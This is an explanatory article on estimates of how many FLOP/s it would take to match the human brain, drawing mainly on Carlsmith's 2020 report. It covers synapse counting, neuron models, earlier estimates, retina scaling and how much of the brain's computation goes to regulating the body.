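# The human brain's computational budget and the share spent on running the body

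## What the estimates measure and what counts as maintenance

The human brain's computational budget is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to do what a brain does. Researchers usually state it in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). AI forecasters have used such figures for decades because the brain is the one familiar example of a system with human abilities. Two early forecasters, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, tried to predict when computers would match the brain. Published estimates run from about 1e12 (a one followed by twelve zeros) to far above 1e21 operations per second.

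One influential estimate within that range comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance of tasks. The figure covers the entire brain, but part of what the brain does is keep the body alive by pacing breathing, adjusting the heartbeat, holding temperature steady and controlling the release of hormones. AI software has no body to maintain, so how much of the 1e15 FLOP/s is a useful guide for AI depends on what the figure measures and which brain activities count as running the body.

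### Neurons, synapses and operations

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches and ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals into the tiny gap between the cells. These chemicals raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage, making it more or less likely to produce a spike.

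Brain estimates usually count "spikes through synapses", where one unit is one spike arriving at one synapse. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, or about 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Carlsmith's (2020) summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, puts the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 1e14 of them per second. A person doing one operation a second would need about three million years to do as many as the chip can do in one second.

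An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by so many orders of magnitude that removing an ordinary fraction makes little difference by comparison. Removing half of an estimate lowers it by less than a third of an order of magnitude, and lowering it by a full order of magnitude means removing 90 percent.

Run-time compute, which operates a finished system, is different from training compute, which produces it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A V100 GPU at full speed would need a ten-thousandth of a second to classify the picture and a little over a day to train the network. The 1e15 figure for the brain is an estimate of run-time compute. Using it to estimate the compute needed to train a comparable AI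 takes further assumptions, which are unrelated to the share of the brain's computation spent on running the body.

FLOP/s also measure only one of the resources a computer needs. Carlsmith's figures assume adequate memory and communication speed, which real machines often lack. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory its synapses required, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

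### Why a brain has no single FLOP/s figure

The brain does not perform floating point operations (FLOPs), though some of its processes resemble them. When spikes change the voltage of a receiving neuron, for example, the cell is arguably adding. Other relevant chemical processes match no basic arithmetic step, and a computer might need many FLOPs to imitate them. Counting something other than FLOPs does not solve the problem, because "operation" has no fixed meaning either. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often each second than spikes pass through synapses. Counting channel openings therefore gives a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power than counting spikes, even if both counts are correct.

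Carlsmith explains his approach with an analogy about a town that wants to build a brick bridge across the local river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. The river has only one bridge, so the builders study it. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel. If this works, they learn that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the minimum needed, since a cleverer design might use far fewer. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no answer until the purpose of the comparison is specified.

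Carlsmith's 1e15 is an estimate of a sufficient budget, which could be far above the minimum. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, expected the gap to be small for at least some tasks that use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs nearly as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain does, it is also enough for what remains after subtracting the computation used to run the body. Including that computation can therefore make a sufficient budget larger than it needs to be, but can't make it insufficient.

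Carlsmith distinguishes four concepts that people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. The simplest is the FLOP/s required to match the brain's task performance by any method. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how efficient algorithms can in theory become, and the brain offers only indirect evidence about that.

Another concept also requires the computer to work in a brain-like way, but it's unclear how brain-like it must be. Presumably a simulation need not track every molecule. But a program that copies only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, and does everything else in whatever way is fastest, hardly seems brain-like. Carlsmith found no principled way to draw a line between these extremes.

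A different approach is to require findability and estimate the FLOP/s of a system that a stated process could discover. That process might be machine learning, an imagined rerun of evolution or a team of engineers. Among these measures, Carlsmith prefers the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems of this ability will use, because it bears most directly on when they will arrive. However, estimating it requires forecasting a research programme.

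The remaining concept covers various other comparisons with computers. The most promising uses the FLOP/s sufficient to do any task that a perfect programmer could get the brain to perform. It does well on a sensible test, which is whether the same method gives the correct FLOP/s for a real computer. Many methods fail this test. For example, a V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second, so an investigator who did not understand the chip and budgeted one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its real capacity. For a brain, it is difficult to say which interventions would count as programming it and which would amount to rebuilding it.

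How much can be subtracted for running the body depends on what is being estimated. Carlsmith's most specific probabilities concern a brain-like model with a unit for every neuron and every synapse. By definition, that model includes the neurons that pace breathing, so nothing can be subtracted. Those neurons can be left out if the standard is task performance alone. Carlsmith's main question uses that standard and covers only cognitive tasks, excluding any that are particular to the brain's biology. On a natural reading, that already excludes regulating a heartbeat. His examples are reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and solving newly written problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. The 1e15 estimate therefore doesn't match the tasks, which leave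 out running the body, because the cell counts behind it cover the whole brain.

### Four meanings of maintenance

How large the mismatch is depends on what goes into the category of maintenance, and the word can cover at least four things.

Bodily regulation is the neural control of heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure, temperature, digestion, hormones, hunger and sleep. For example, when a person stands up, blood sinks towards the legs and the pressure in the upper body drops. Stretch-sensitive nerve endings in the large arteries fire less, and circuits at the base of the brain respond within seconds by speeding up the heart and narrowing blood vessels. This is computation in the same sense as recognising a face, because neurons receive signals, transform them and send signals out, but an AI without a body could omit all bodily regulation.

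Cellular upkeep is the work that brain cells do to stay alive and intact, such as replacing worn-out proteins in a neuron's membrane. This work takes energy but sends no message to any other cell, so a count of spikes through synapses doesn't include it. An AI leaves it out automatically. There is also usually no need to subtract upkeep from an estimate of the brain's computation. Reducing 1e15 by the fraction of the brain's energy spent on upkeep would remove something that was never in the total. The exception is an estimate that starts from the brain's power consumption, which includes the energy used for upkeep.

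Maintenance is harder to separate from learning and computation than the protein example suggests. Lasting changes at a synapse can require the cell to build new receptors, the molecules that detect incoming chemicals. Making a receptor to replace a worn one is maintenance, while making an extra one that strengthens the synapse after an experience is learning, although much of the chemistry is the same. Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, are also hard to classify. Carlsmith cites a 2019 study by Mu and colleagues in which a type of glial cell in zebrafish accumulated evidence that the animal's current actions were failing and then drove a change in behaviour, which goes beyond the support work biologists traditionally assigned to glia.

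Background activity is signalling that continues throughout the brain when a person is doing no set task, such as when lying still with closed eyes. It consists of ordinary spikes crossing synapses, so any estimate that multiplies synapses by a time-averaged firing rate includes it. Its purpose is only partly clear, since some of it regulates the body but some may serve memory or planning. An image classifier performs 1e10 FLOP for each picture and none between pictures, so at least some artificial systems work without background activity. A system with the brain's full range of abilities might still need it, so it would be rash to count it all as maintenance.

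Sensorimotor control is the processing of the senses and the control of movement. To keep a standing person balanced, the brain combines signals from the inner ear, eyes and joints, and continually corrects the tension in the muscles. This is computation, but whether an AI could omit it depends on the job. Software that writes code can take in and produce text without the eyes and fingers a human programmer uses. But Carlsmith wants a budget that covers every task a brain can perform, including neurosurgery and calligraphy, which he says plausibly rely on the brain's machinery for movement. For tasks that also need a body, he counts only the FLOP/s needed to replicate the brain's part. Sensorimotor control therefore needs to be counted separately from bodily regulation. Combining them would greatly overstate how much of the brain could be left out of a robot, or even a system that can see.

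### Cases on the border

One way to test these boundaries is to imagine the brain without a body and ask which signals would no longer be useful. Signals that regulate blood pressure would clearly be useless, but the answer is harder for signals about the body's state that also affect thought.

A hungry shopper might have to choose between a long walk to a cheap supermarket and a short walk to an expensive one. The hunger comes from interoception, the brain's sensing of the state of the body. Without a body, that signal would disappear, but the brain could still weigh price against distance. If the same neurons do both jobs, their spikes do not divide neatly into a bodily part and a cognitive part, so any percentage assigned to each part is a convention.

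Fear is even harder to classify as maintenance or cognition. Carlsmith quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch on how the sound of stealthy footsteps at night can make the heart pound, bring out sweat and put all the senses on full alert. The pounding heart is an example of allostasis, the regulation of the body by anticipating its needs, because it speeds up blood flow before the person starts to run. An AI has no use for a pounding heart, but it might well have a use for heightened attention when something dangerous seems close. Koch was describing how far the brain's modulatory chemistry reaches. Where the same chemistry serves both the heart and the senses, sorting by chemical or by brain region will not separate maintenance from cognition. This may have only a modest effect on the estimates, since Carlsmith expected such chemical signals to add little to the FLOP/s budget because many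 of them act slowly and on whole groups of cells at once.

The timing of sleep counts as bodily regulation, but a sleeping brain also consolidates memories, which is learning. Carlsmith argues that a budget for everything the brain can do must cover learning, because acquiring new skills is one of the things it does. He also allows that many tasks, such as tying one's shoes, need little learning once a person knows how. An AI whose parameters stay fixed after training could leave consolidation out of its run-time budget, but the equivalent computation would still belong in its training budget.

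Because of mixed cases like these, the maintenance share is a range even in principle. The lower end includes only signals that do nothing but regulate the body, and the upper end includes every signal that contributes to regulation, whatever else it does.

### Why one function can have several shares

The size of a share also depends on whether it is measured in neurons or energy. According to figures that Carlsmith collected, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, holds about 69 billion neurons, around 80 percent of the brain's total. It makes up only about 10 percent of the brain's mass, and he infers from its weight and its lower consumption per gram that it uses less than 10 percent of the brain's energy. If an AI could do without a cerebellum, subtracting its share of neurons would reduce a whole-brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s to about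 2e14, while subtracting its share of energy would leave more than 9e14.

The two results differ because most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which have relatively few synapses each. Mass and energy use are also imperfect measures, because a region's mass includes its wiring and supporting cells, and its energy use includes cellular upkeep. Two regions that pass the same number of spikes through synapses can therefore differ in both.

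A region's share of the brain's computation also depends on how the estimator counts operations. If the estimator counts each spike through a synapse, a region's share depends on how many synapses it has and how often spikes reach them, so small, sparsely connected neurons such as the granule cells of the cerebellum add little. But a model also has to compute whether each neuron fires, and many models do so at fixed time steps, perhaps a thousand times a second, whether or not any spike arrives. If these updates make up most of the computation, a region's share depends mainly on its number of neurons, and the granule cells add a great deal because there are so many of them.

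The same ambiguity applies to the circuits that run the body. No published study appears to have measured what fraction of the brain's computation goes to bodily regulation. Every figure for it is inferred from neuron counts, mass, energy use or function, and two such inferences about the same tissue can differ by a factor of eight, as they do for the cerebellum.

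## Estimates from counting neurons, synapses and spikes

Most estimates of the brain's computation multiply the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the amount of arithmetic needed to reproduce one spike's effect. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A program can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry as long as it turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones.

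### The standard calculation

The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes pass through synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

All three inputs are uncertain. Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to see without an electron microscope, and begin to decay shortly after death. Firing rates are also hard to measure. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10. These recordings may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them. Carlsmith gave most weight to the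 energy each spike uses, which suggests an average below one spike per second. Several of the experts he consulted used 1 to 10 instead, and a true average of 10 would raise the top of his range by an order of magnitude.

The low figure of 1 FLOP counts each spike's arrival at a synapse as one addition. Each synapse has a weight, a number for how much a spike there raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and the program adds that weight to a running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The weights can also have low precision. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that the strength of a synapse carries at least 4.7 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 26 levels. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be adequate.

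Simple addition leaves out some of what a real synapse does. The effect of a spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds as ion channels open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP to reproduce that time course. Chance also affects whether a spike releases any chemical signal. At some synapses it does so less than 10 percent of the time, and at others more than 90 percent. Carlsmith expects this randomness to take little computation to imitate, because a program can draw from a simple probability distribution. However, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways. The high figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple addition misses.

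The calculation counts no computation at a synapse while no spike is arriving. At one spike per second, a synapse is idle almost all the time, so the estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

### Firing decisions and learning

Working out when each neuron fires may take a significant share of the computation in models that update neurons at fixed time steps. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but these models may update each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 times as often as a spike reaches a synapse, which roughly cancels the difference.

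The computation required then depends on how much detail the neuron model includes. The simplest option is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of AI systems that outputs its total input, or zero if that total is negative. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce the main firing patterns of cortical neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the separate currents of charged atoms that flow through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith scaled each model to 1e11 neurons, rounding up from 86 billion.

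| Model of the neuron | Arithmetic per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 1e17 |

Carlsmith used the top and bottom of this table as his range for firing decisions. He thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models have done fairly well at predicting when real neurons fire. Naud and Gerstner (2012) reviewed such models and reported that they predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the large cells common in the cortex. But those tests used cells in a dish, and the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input. The tests therefore can't show whether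 a simple model can account for what happens in the dendrites.

Learning takes additional computation. The simplest learning rules in neuroscience are Hebbian, meaning a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the neurons on either side of it. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI systems, works backwards through a network to find which way to adjust each weight, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed a more complex synapse, with several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith guesses, with little confidence, that such a synapse would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single weight.

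Other forms of learning are too rare to add much to the total. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5 percent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit. Overall, Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for learning, the same ceiling as for transmitting the spike. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a higher figure because the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has considerably more channels than synapses.

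The three budgets add up to 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith kept 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough to justify the difference. He judged from this and other methods that 1e15 is probably enough, and he put the chance that more than 1e21 is required below 10 percent. Both are personal judgements by a trained philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

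### Why earlier estimates disagreed

Researchers had been doing versions of this multiplication for about thirty years before Carlsmith. The table below lists seven of them, with inputs that Carlsmith collected. Two are by Kurzweil, and the other five are by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sarpeshkar. Several of them rounded their figures, so some rows don't multiply exactly.

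| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Operations per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas (1996) | 1e13 | 10 | 1/64 | 1e12 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 |
| Merkle (1989) | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 |
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4e14 | 5 | 50 | 6e16 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5e14 | 100 | 5 | 1e17 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 1e14 | 200 | 1,000 | 1e19 |

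The units differ too. Freitas counted each spike as one bit and packed 64 bits into each computer operation, while Bostrom counted five bits per spike and called each bit an operation. Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOP consists of 40 for the time course of the signal and 10 for learning.

Most of the disagreement among the simpler estimates comes from the firing rate. At one spike per second, Merkle's total would fall to 1e15, the same as Tegmark's. Bostrom's would fall to 2.5e15 and Kurzweil's 1999 figure to 1e14. The remaining differences among these four come from their synapse counts and Bostrom's factor of five. The rates of 100 and 200 spikes per second look far too high as averages. In 2005 Kurzweil derived his rate from the five milliseconds he thought a connection needs to reset, which makes it a maximum.

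Kurzweil's 2005 total is large mostly because he assumed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions inside dendrites. He meant the total as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's mind. Even at one spike per second, it would be 1e17 calculations per second.

Many of the other estimates lie within two orders of magnitude of each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they share one method. Carlsmith points out that if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide. People still use figures from this method. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) measures the world's computing capacity in human brains, counting each brain as 1e16 FLOP/s from a published range of 1e15 to 1e17, and treats the resulting counts as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

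### Routes to higher figures

If a program has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, then 1e14 to 1e15 synapses require 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. At 1 FLOP per update, the low end of this budget equals the top of Carlsmith's range. Shorter time steps would raise the budget. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and ten-microsecond steps throughout the brain would bring the total to between 1e19 and 1e20 FLOP per second.

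A program may be able to skip idle synapses. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), who ran large simulations of the cortex, updated neurons on a fixed clock but synapses only when a spike arrived. Learning may be harder to simulate this way, because chemical changes in a synapse between spikes can affect how it responds to the next one. If a model has to track those changes continuously, the higher budget applies to learning, even if not to transmission.

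Accounting for dendrites could also raise the estimate, because their inputs can interact instead of simply adding up, and dendrites can produce their own spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites in living animals spiked five to ten times as often as their cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. In a neuron with 1,000 inputs, summing the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP, and a final nonlinear step, such as comparing the total with a threshold, might take 10 more. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises from 1,010 FLOP to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more of these steps than it has inputs, so they could multiply the total by at most about eleven.

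But Amodei's argument works only if the program already processes every input at every time step, whereas a budget that counts spikes includes an input only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike a second, the neuron gets about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. Computing 100 branches every millisecond, even at 1 FLOP each, would then increase the neuron's compute about a hundredfold. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty in how much compute firing decisions require.

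#### One neuron as a deep network

The most striking evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computation comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They fed random patterns of spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a single pyramidal neuron from the cortex. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the model cell's voltage and whether it would fire. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. They also removed the currents through NMDA receptors, one type of receptor for incoming chemical signals, from the cell model. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units was then enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

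Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond, more than half of them in the first layer, which takes in 1,278 synaptic inputs. That comes to 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, or two million times his central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s.

The scaling step probably overestimates the total because it treats every neuron in the brain as a large cortical cell, including the cerebellum's many granule cells. Leaving out the cerebellum alone would reduce the total to about 4e20. Beniaguev and colleagues also called their network's size an upper bound, since a more thorough search might find a smaller network that predicts equally well. They also required it to predict voltage and spike timing very precisely, perhaps more precisely than the rest of the brain needs.

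A deeper objection is that the size of the network needed to predict a system doesn't measure what the system can do. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. To test whether neurons are different, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task suited to a seven-layer network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for a high estimate of the brain's computational budget. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical a single neuron could do it.

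The 2e21 estimate could also be too low, because the network imitated a simulated cell, and the simulation may have left out important features of the living one. Running the original cell model takes far more computation than running the network that imitates it, and Carlsmith's very loose estimate for a whole brain of such cells is 1e24.

#### How far down the detail goes

In a 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. A model of the activity of populations of neurons would need 1e15 FLOP/s, and a network of individual spiking neurons 1e18. Tracking the metabolome, the small molecules involved in each cell's metabolism, would take 1e25, the states of protein complexes 1e27, and the random behaviour of single molecules 1e43.

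The figure for spiking neurons looks low by the arithmetic used elsewhere, since 1e15 components at 10 FLOP per component and 1,000 time steps a second would require 1e19 FLOP per second. An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation suggested that most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. That range spans seven orders of magnitude, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

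The higher levels of detail require more computation, but there is no evidence that thought depends on them. Proteins matter to a neuron, but a program that reproduces the neuron's spikes accurately captures most of what those proteins contribute to the rest of the brain. To justify the 1e27 estimate, someone would have to show that no description of the cell that needs less computation predicts its signals well enough.

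Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, used a more speculative method to estimate 6.24e18 FLOP/s. They propose that neurons form spherical groups which store and process information through repeating or irregular patterns of activity. The simulations they report in most detail involved isolated groups of five or ten neurons, so a figure for the brain's 86 billion neurons requires a large extrapolation. In the densely connected groups, neurons fired at average rates of roughly 76 to 340 times a second, hundreds of times faster than the average Carlsmith uses for a living brain.

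### What brain simulations add

Large simulations provide another check on how much computation the brain needs, because their builders have to supply computing power for every operation. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who has led large brain-simulation projects, gave 1e18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and, in a 2018 talk, about 4e29 FLOP/s for one that includes molecules. These figures cover the detail a neuroscientist might want to study, so they can be much higher than the computation needed to perform tasks.

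*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes feasibility studies in which large clusters of graphics chips simulated simplified neurons at close to the scale of the human brain. A single graphics chip can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. The report identifies memory and the speed of communication between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating brains the size of a mammal's, ahead of raw processing power.

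Running a network with as many neurons as a brain is also different from reproducing what the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes. They list gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), particular proteins, glia and chemical modulators among the features that an emulation might need. Until researchers know which of these matter, a human-sized simulation with simplified neurons can't confirm that simplified neurons are enough.

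The nematode worm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal for testing how much detail a neuron model needs. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Giving each neuron a full Hodgkin-Huxley model would take less than 1e9 FLOP/s, about a hundred-thousandth of what a V100 can do. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues report progress since then, with models that have simulated bodies and reproduce specific behaviours. The main obstacle is missing data about how the neurons behave. Researchers therefore can't yet use the worm to settle how much detail is needed, even though existing hardware could run the simulation at almost any level in dispute.

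### Routes to lower figures

Counting every neuron separately may overestimate the computation a computer would need to match the brain, because large groups of neurons often act together. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) reported that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons tends to stay within about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers would describe most of what the network is doing at a given moment. One explanation is that single neurons are noisy, and the brain can get a reliable signal by averaging over many of them. A digital computer doesn't have this problem, so it could store the value once.

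If a program could track ten variables instead of thousands of neurons, the budget might fall by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith said he would investigate this first if he had more time. But laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and their neural activity might be more varied across everything they can do.

Firing decisions could also take less computation than the table of neuron models suggests. Christiano suggested letting inputs accumulate over a period and then computing the whole pattern of output spikes at once. Sarpeshkar counted a firing decision only when a neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOP each. With 1e11 neurons firing once a second, that comes to about 1e14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what it would take to run the same Hodgkin-Huxley equations continuously.

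Counting synapses could also overestimate the brain's computation, just as counting a V100's transistors gives 2e19 FLOP/s instead of 1e14. Simulating a processor at such a low level takes a lot of computation too. Programmers once simulated every transistor of the 6502, a simple processor that ran at about 1 megahertz. On a computer running at about 1 gigahertz, the simulated chip ran at 1 kilohertz, so each of its cycles took roughly a million cycles of the newer machine.

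Better data might not reveal the right level at which to model the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They could observe and alter any part of it, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. They found interesting structure in the data, but nothing that meaningfully described how the chip processes information.

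The chip comparison can't provide a correction factor, however. Engineers design transistors so that almost nothing about them matters except whether they are on or off. Neurons did not evolve under that constraint, so an estimate that counts only spikes could just as easily leave something out. Carlsmith nevertheless found the arguments for smaller budgets more convincing than those for larger ones, but noted that showing a budget is enough is generally easier than showing that nothing smaller would do.

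### The cost of spikes that run the body

These calculations count every spike equally, wherever in the brain it occurs. Suppose a neuron in the brainstem helps to pace breathing, and each of its 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, transmission at its synapses takes 1,000 to 100,000 FLOP/s. The estimate is the same for a neuron in the cortex that receives as many spikes, whatever it contributes to thought. The total therefore includes the computation used to run the body, but the calculations don't separate it from the rest.

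Estimating the share spent on running the body would require synapse counts and firing rates for each region, but the standard calculation uses averages for the whole brain. The average firing rate is also based largely on the cortex, because Carlsmith relied on an energy-based estimate for that region. If the circuits that run the body fire more often than this average, they account for more of the computation than their number of synapses suggests. For example, hypothetical circuits with 1 percent of the brain's synapses that received spikes ten times as often as the rest would account for about 9 percent of the spikes through synapses. Measurements can't yet provide all the missing figures. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no technique has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

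Even estimates of the total number of synapses are too rough to show whether they include the regulatory circuits. Sarpeshkar gave 2.4e14 for the human cortex in 1997 and the same number for the whole brain in 2010. Sharma gives 1e14 to 1e15 for the cortex and Carlsmith gives the same range for the whole brain, a tenfold range that is too wide to distinguish the two.

Carlsmith's total leaves out some of the brain's signals to the body. Neurons release certain hormones into the blood through the pituitary gland, and Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimated that a nerve ending there may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of hormone. Carlsmith added nothing to his budget for slow chemical signals like these, but he counted the spikes that trigger them in full, so those spikes account for almost all of the computation his estimate assigns to hormonal control.

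Modelling neurons can take far more computation than doing their job. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and the neuroscientist Eve Marder and her collaborators have reproduced those rhythms with models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type. At about 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron, modelling the circuit takes roughly 3e7 FLOP/s. If the circuit only has to keep a rhythm, a program could probably do that with a few operations per beat and no model neurons. Marder cautioned that the living circuit also moves smoothly between different modes of operation, which most models fail to capture. Either way, an estimate based on counting neurons assigns the circuit the full 3e7 FLOP/s, even though software that doesn't have to control a stomach wouldn't need the circuit at all.

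## Estimates from machine equivalents, physical limits and signal traffic

Counting neurons and synapses gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, which assumes that a model based on counting spikes has the right level of detail. Other methods are meant to avoid this assumption by starting from machines that already do part of the brain's work, the energy the brain uses, or the rate at which signals move through it.

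### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the easiest parts of the nervous system to compare with a machine, because researchers understand what it does fairly well and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998) used this similarity in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* to estimate the computing power needed to match the whole brain.

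About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals whether there is an edge or motion in a small patch of the image. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Matching the retina therefore takes 1e6 × 100 × 10, or 1e9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that ratio to get 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

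Moravec checked his estimate of 1e14 instructions per second against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3e12 instructions per second on a general-purpose computer. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain's true figure were 1e16, the same match would imply an efficiency of about 1 in 3,000, which is no easier to rule out.

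Dividing 1e14 instructions per second among 1e11 neurons gives each neuron only 1,000 per second. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating how much computation very efficient programs would need to imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Carlsmith therefore looked at neural networks trained to predict the retina's output spikes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one on salamander cells. It would need about 2.2e10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells, or roughly 1e7 per cell, which scales to roughly 1e13 for a human retina. A network that Batty and colleagues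 (2017) trained on primate cells implies about 1e14 if each cell needs its own copy of the network.

These figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times as high as Moravec's, but the networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. The salamander network uses 2.2e10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. Image classifiers can process much larger colour images, and name the objects in them, with about half as many FLOP/s. The researchers also had little reason to look for the smallest network that would work.

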